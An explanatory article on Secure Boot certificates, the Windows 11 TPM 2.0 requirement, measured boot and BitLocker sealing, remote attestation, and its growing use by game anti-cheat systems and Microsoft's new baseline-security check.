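A later change affected Linux users more directly. Microsoft calls PCs that meet stricter security requirements "Secured-core", and most of them are for businesses. Starting in 2022, these PCs had to ship with the third-party certificate disabled, according to Lenovo's instructions for its Linux customers. With that certificate disabled, Secure Boot accepts Windows but rejects shim.

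Garrett ran into this on a new ThinkPad Z13, a Lenovo laptop with Microsoft's Pluton security processor. A Linux USB stick failed to start for no obvious reason, and he found that the firmware did not trust the third-party certificate. He objected that restricting a PC to Windows by default "provides no security benefit" and makes it harder for people to run the system they want. OMG! Linux, which reported his findings, blamed Lenovo, while Lenovo attributes the restriction to Microsoft in its instructions.

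To start Linux, the owner presses Enter and then F1 during start-up, opens the Secure Boot menu, turns on "Allow Microsoft 3rd Party UEFI CA" and saves the change. Secure Boot stays on. This takes a minute for someone who knows about the setting, but newcomers again have to find it on these PCs, which Fedora had gone to Microsoft in 2012 to prevent.

The security argument for the default is that it reduces the attack surface, the amount of code in which an attacker can look for a usable flaw. A PC that runs only Windows does not need to trust every shim Microsoft has signed. With the third-party certificate off, neither BootHole nor the flawed shims that ESET identified in 2026 would have endangered it. Garrett's claim that the default has "no security benefit" is therefore hard to accept, although he was right about the burden on users.

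Other PCs generally kept the older default. The NSA describes the usual factory settings as "fairly open" to mainstream operating systems and says it is unusual for the third-party certificate to be removed.

### BlackLotus and PKfail

Secure Boot stops simple bootkits of the kind Garrett described in 2012. Nobody can say how many infections this has prevented, but it forces attackers to find a flaw in something the PC already trusts.

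BlackLotus, a bootkit that became public in 2023, used a flaw in the Windows bootloader. An infected PC would report that Secure Boot was on and working even though it no longer protected the later stages of start-up. Turning off the third-party certificate did not help, because the flawed bootloader was Microsoft's own. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* says that the malware affects all Windows devices with Secure Boot on, though an attacker first needs administrator rights or physical access.

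Microsoft could fix the bootloader quickly, but the old copies still had valid signatures, and there were too many of them to fit in the revocation list on many PCs. BootHole had exposed the same shortage of space three years earlier. Microsoft eventually added other ways to block the old copies, but its instructions in July 2025 still told administrators to install an update, assess the effect on their own machines and only then enforce the block. For more than two years, a fully updated PC could therefore still trust a bootloader known to be dangerous.

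PKfail, which came to light in 2024, was a failure by PC makers, not a flaw in the design of Secure Boot. Some makers had shipped computers with a test platform key supplied by a firmware or motherboard company instead of their own key. Private halves of such test keys had leaked, and anyone who had one could approve any software they chose. Secure Boot depends on each manufacturer protecting its keys, and buyers have no easy way to tell whether it has.

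Both cases strengthen the argument for giving owners control of the keys. NSA's *UEFI Secure Boot Customization* (2020) shows organisations how to trust less software than the factory settings do, so that they can block vulnerable software before Microsoft revokes it. The agency admits that this is difficult to set up and maintain. It recommends restoring the factory keys to fix most faulty configurations, but on a PC affected by PKfail the factory platform key is the leaked one. The owner of such a PC needs either a firmware update from the maker or a menu that allows a different key.

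## The TPM 2.0 requirement in Windows 11

In June 2021 Microsoft announced that Windows 11 would officially support only PCs with a TPM 2.0. Microsoft had required Secure Boot for the Windows logo, so that rule mainly concerned companies that built PCs. The TPM rule also affected people who wanted to upgrade a computer they already owned.

A TPM keeps a record of what the computer starts but, unlike Secure Boot, does not stop unapproved software from starting. It only responds to commands, as Microsoft's *TPM recommendations* explains. The record can determine whether the TPM releases a secret, such as the key to an encrypted disk, and the TPM can also sign the record as evidence for another computer. Some TPMs are separate chips on the motherboard, while others are part of a larger chip or run as firmware in a protected area of the processor. Pluton, Microsoft's security processor, can also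 serve as a TPM.

### How the record protects a disk key

The TPM keeps its record in a few registers, each of which holds one value. Software cannot set a register to a value of its choice. It can only "extend" the register, using a rule given in Microsoft's *PCR banks on TPM 2.0 devices*:

new value = hash(old value followed by measurement)

The measurement is usually the hash of the next program to run. The firmware measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the next part of the operating system, and so on. This process is called measured boot. A bootloader that malware has altered cannot leave itself out of the record, because the firmware has already measured it. The registers go back to zero only when the whole computer resets.

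A toy hash shows why one change matters. It writes the register's old value and the new measurement side by side, divides the resulting number by 97 and keeps the remainder. For example, the register holds 12 after the firmware step below. The normal bootloader's measurement is 35, so the hash divides 1235 by 97, and the remainder, 71, becomes the register's new value.

| Program measured | Measurement, normal start | Register | Measurement, altered bootloader | Register |
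| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (Computer resets) | | 00 | | 00 |
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | 35 | 71 | 36 | 72 |
| Windows loader | 48 | 67 | 48 | 70 |

Windows "seals" the disk key to the value 67: the TPM encrypts the key and will decrypt it only while the register holds 67. Suppose malware then alters the bootloader. The altered bootloader still runs, but the register ends at 70 even though the Windows loader is unchanged, so the key stays sealed and the disk stays unreadable. With this toy hash, an attacker could easily find an extra measurement that brings the register back to 67. Nobody knows a practical way to do that with a real hash such as SHA-256.

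*Trusted hardware*, the notes for an MIT security lecture, includes a demonstration on a real TPM. The lecturer seals the word "secret" to the current value of one register and then unseals it. After he or she extends that register with the hash of "hello world", the same unseal command fails.

BitLocker, the disk encryption in Windows, relies on sealing. Without a TPM, the owner has to type a password before Windows loads or carry the key on a USB stick. With a TPM, a laptop that starts normally gets its key automatically, and a thief who moves the disk to another computer cannot read it. But the TPM cannot distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, so before Windows replaces its boot code, it has to seal the key to the value that the new code will produce. Otherwise, the owner will need a recovery password.

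The record also shows only which programs the computer loaded, so a program with a serious bug still produces the expected measurement. According to the MIT notes, an attacker with physical access to some motherboards could reset the TPM without resetting the processor by shorting a pin, then feed the TPM the measurements of a clean start.

### Remote attestation and Palladium

Remote attestation lets another computer check the record, such as when a company's server checks what an employee's laptop has started. The server sends the laptop a random number, and the TPM signs this number together with its register values, using a private key that never leaves the TPM. The laptop also sends a log of the programs it measured. The server checks the signature, then repeats the hash calculation for every log entry. If someone has deleted an entry, the result won't match the signed value. The random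 number prevents the laptop from reusing an old, clean report, and a certificate from the TPM's manufacturer shows that the key belongs to a real TPM rather than to software imitating one.

The company in this example owns the laptop, but the MIT notes point out that attestation is also suited to checking on the owner. A film distributor could use it to check that a customer's PC runs a version of Windows that won't copy the film.

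Microsoft had met strong opposition to this idea after it described Palladium, a 2002 plan to combine security hardware with a protected part of Windows. Supporters of free software attacked it as a way for companies to control other people's computers, and Microsoft shelved most of it. MSPoweruser's *All new Windows 10 PCs to have Trusted Platform Module 2.0* blames the outcry for setting trusted computing back a decade and leaving Windows open to malware.

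In a comment on the Linux news site LWN titled *In other words, DRM from top to bottom*, brinkmd (2009) wrote that nobody objected to disk encryption, which could work even if the owner knew every key in the machine. According to brinkmd, the dispute was about remote attestation, which depends on a key that the owner must not know, because an owner who had it could sign a false report.

### Which PCs Windows 11 left out

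By the time Microsoft announced Windows 11 in 2021, new PCs had needed a TPM 2.0 for five years. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* quoted the company as saying it would enforce the rule through Windows certification from 28 July 2016. Business computers often had a TPM already, but consumer machines generally did not. The rule covered new models and major hardware updates, and PC makers had to ship the TPM switched on. It drew far less attention than the 2021 announcement, probably because it did not affect computers people already owned.

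The TPM rule alone excluded fewer PCs than the reaction in 2021 implied. Practical 365's *Windows 11 TPM Requirement in Context* predicted that business PCs would be largely unaffected, though some owners would have to turn on the TPM in the firmware menus. Microsoft's *Enable TPM 2.0 on your PC* is for those owners, and states that most PCs from the previous five years can run TPM 2.0. People who had built their own computers were more likely to find the TPM switched off, and some bought a separate chip.

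Windows 11 also required a processor on Microsoft's approved list, which users could not satisfy by changing a firmware setting. With a few exceptions, the list starts with Intel's eighth generation, which went on sale in 2017. A laptop sold early that year could have a working TPM 2.0 and still not qualify. Microsoft justified this rule separately, saying that newer processors support protections that isolate sensitive parts of Windows from the rest of the system. The processor list was often the cause when critics blamed the TPM for making recent PCs obsolete.

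Secure Boot, by contrast, does not have to be on. Microsoft's *Windows 11 and Secure Boot* (2021) says that a Windows 10 PC only has to be capable of it to upgrade to Windows 11. Someone who turned Secure Boot off to run Linux could therefore upgrade without turning it back on.

Practical 365 wrote that potentially more than a billion Windows 10 devices would need replacing over time, but this figure overstates how many PCs the new rules excluded. Microsoft put the number of Windows users at just over a billion in 2021, so the figure covers nearly every Windows PC, including those that qualified for the upgrade and those that would have worn out anyway.

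As the end of Windows 10 approached, Microsoft ruled out relaxing the TPM requirement. In *TPM 2.0*, a post on Microsoft's blog for IT administrators, Hosking (2024) called the chip "a non-negotiable standard for the future of Windows" and told organisations not to disable the installer's TPM check. People who could not upgrade would be able to buy 12 more months of security updates for $30 (Neowin, *Microsoft*). Microsoft later offered home users the same updates free if they backed up their settings to a Microsoft account.

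Regular support for Windows 10 ended on 14 October 2025. PCs that did not meet the Windows 11 requirements kept working, but they received no more security fixes without the support extension. The TPM requirement was meant to improve security, but it made keeping a safe computer more expensive for the owners of these PCs.

### Microsoft's evidence

Microsoft argued for the requirement in *Windows 11 enables security by design from the chip to the cloud*, a post published with the June 2021 announcement. It said the TPM would keep encryption keys and passwords in hardware, where malware could not reach them. The TPM would also strengthen BitLocker and Windows Hello, which lets people sign in with a face, a fingerprint or a PIN, and businesses could use attestation to check a PC before giving it access to sensitive data. As evidence of the threat, Microsoft said attackers had targeted the firmware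 of 83% of businesses, but only 29% were putting resources into protecting it.

Both figures come from *Security Signals* (2021), a survey that Microsoft commissioned, and the post misstates the second. A research agency questioned 1,000 security decision-makers at large companies in five countries. The 83% is the share who "claim" at least one firmware attack in the previous two years, so it depends on what companies noticed and what they considered an attack. The 29% is firmware's share of security budgets, not the share of businesses that spend money on it. Firmware was hardly neglected, since 98% of the companies had taken at least one step to protect it. Its 29% of the budgets compares with 32% for hardware and 39% for software, although only 17% of respondents considered firmware the most vulnerable of the three.

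Microsoft had reported the budget figure correctly three months earlier, in *New Security Signals study shows firmware attacks on the rise*. But in that post it also said attacks on firmware had grown more than fivefold in four years, citing the US National Vulnerability Database, which lists known flaws rather than attacks.

The June post's other main figure was that Secured-core PCs are "twice as resistant to malware infection". The March post attributes this to Microsoft's own threat data and gives no method. Even if the figure is right, it is weak evidence of the TPM's effect, because Secured-core PCs have many other protections and most belong to businesses, which often have staff to look after them. Many of the ordinary PCs in the comparison probably also had a TPM 2.0 because of the 2016 rule. Microsoft (2023) later quoted David Weston, a Microsoft vice president responsible for Windows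 security, as saying only that Secured-core PCs are "more resilient to malware".

The strongest argument for the TPM is that it helps protect data on lost and stolen laptops by letting Windows encrypt the disk without asking the owner to do anything. Neowin reported that BitLocker is on by default from version 24H2 of Windows 11. Microsoft's list of features shows that BitLocker and Windows Hello can work without a TPM, but few people would put up with a second password or a USB key every time they started their computer.

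### The argument that attestation serves other companies

Some members of secret.club, a group of security researchers, offered a different explanation in 2021. "It's not about you; it's about them," they wrote, meaning companies that would like to check a customer's PC before serving it. They agreed that BitLocker is excellent protection against theft, but they worried that once nearly every PC had a TPM, companies could start insisting on this check, called attestation. It had been impractical while most consumer machines lacked the chip.

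Their example was Netflix, which might send a 4K film only to PCs it trusted and a 720p version to the rest. Windows 11 would run if a user patched the installer to skip the TPM check, but Netflix could still refuse to send the 4K version. A software imitation of a TPM would not help either, since each real TPM has a unique key that its manufacturer vouches for. Companies could also choose which manufacturers' TPMs to accept. The group expected Pluton, which uses technology from Microsoft's Xbox console, to give companies more of the control over PCs that they already have over consoles and phones.

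The group also called Microsoft's 83% figure false and said successful firmware attacks were "incredibly rare", but it gave no data for either claim. It was right that a TPM would not protect a buyer from malware planted in the firmware at the factory.

The Netflix prediction has not come true. The Free Software Foundation later claimed that most major streaming services already used the TPM to decrypt video. Garrett (2025), in *The GPU, not the TPM, is the root of hardware DRM*, rejected this because TPMs are far too slow to decrypt video and streaming services' copy protection depends on the graphics processor. Film companies got much of the control that secret.club feared without the TPM. Garrett said he did not know Microsoft's real motive for the requirement.

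### Games that check the computer

The prediction has been much more accurate for online games, which the group had also mentioned. Neowin's *After Battlefield 6, Call of Duty makes Secure Boot, TPM mandatory* reported that in 2025 the publishers of two of the biggest shooting games, Battlefield 6 and Call of Duty: Black Ops 7, announced that PC players would need both a TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot. By September 2026 the Windows version of League of Legends, which otherwise runs on quite old hardware, also needed a TPM 2.0, according to Kicevski's (2026) *League of Legends 2026 Requirements Stay Low, but Windows Needs TPM 2.0*.

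Call of Duty uses remote attestation of the kind secret.club described. A check that runs only on the player's PC is easy to fake, because the cheating software runs there too. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2025) said the game would instead verify the TPM and Secure Boot settings through Microsoft's servers. Since June 2026, players whose PCs fail the check have been limited to one mode in each of two Call of Duty games, and cannot play against people whose PCs pass. Activision's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat™ Update* (2026) adds that one failing PC also restricts everyone else in its group.

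Some of these players have done nothing wrong. Activision acknowledges that faulty firmware, such as certain versions of AMD's firmware TPM, can cause a failure, and says that the manufacturer has to fix it. On a Microsoft support forum, lag_of_duty (2026) reported failing the check with Secure Boot on and a TPM that seemed to work properly. The player said that Intel's server had no certificate for the TPM's key. If that diagnosis is right, the player could not have solved the problem by changing anything on the PC.

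Honest online players also benefit from checks on other people's computers if the checks work, which secret.club's division between "you" and "them" leaves out. It is less clear how well they work. Activision's June update gives no figure for how much cheating the checks have prevented, and that month Techopedia's *Call of Duty's Big Anti-Cheat Battle Is Becoming A Wider PC Security* reported claims that cheaters could bypass them. Activision replied that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw.

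Linux users lose the most. TechSpot observed that the 2025 requirements effectively limited both shooting games to Windows, ruling out the Steam Deck, a popular handheld PC that runs Linux. Epic Games plans to bring its game Fortnite to Linux with similar checks. Its *Awesome Gaming on Linux Without Cheating* (2026) lists requirements including a TPM 2.0, measured boot, Secure Boot and a kernel signed with a "well-known" key. Epic will maintain the list of accepted keys at first, and has invited distributions to apply and outsiders to suggest additions.

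Shim lets owners approve a kernel they have built themselves, and their PCs will start it with Secure Boot on. But Epic's system will reject that kernel, because the owner's personal key is not on its list. Owners still decide what their computers run, but they have to give up Fortnite to run anything Epic has not approved. Epic has this rule because a player could modify a home-built kernel to hide cheating software.

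### A pass-or-fail result for any app

On 17 November 2026, Microsoft's *A verifiable security state with Windows baseline protection* (2026) announced a feature that would make such checks available to every Windows developer. The feature combines eight existing protections, including the TPM and Secure Boot, into one result that any app can request. TechSpot's *Windows 11 will soon grade your PC's security* (2026) explains that an app can request a yes or no, a list of what is missing, or a hardware-backed token that the developer checks on its own servers. The developer then decides whether the app shows a warning or refuses to run. People who test early versions of Windows can already try the feature, and Microsoft plans a wider release in 2027.

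*Windows 11's New Security Check Could Let Game Makers Block Your PC* (Killian, 2026) raised the same concern that secret.club had five years earlier. Adobe, the password manager 1Password, the game launcher Battle.net and the exam software company Schoolyear are all testing the feature, but none has announced plans to lock out PCs that fail. Schoolyear checks students' computers before an exam, which is a reasonable use, but a student whose PC fails may have little choice about changing it.

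PCs with Secure Boot turned off for Linux will fail, even though they can run Windows 11. PCs whose owners turned off a protection called memory integrity will also fail, although Microsoft suggested in 2022 turning it off to make games run faster. Microsoft also plans to raise the standard with each new version, so a PC that passes in 2027 may fail later without any change to its hardware or settings.
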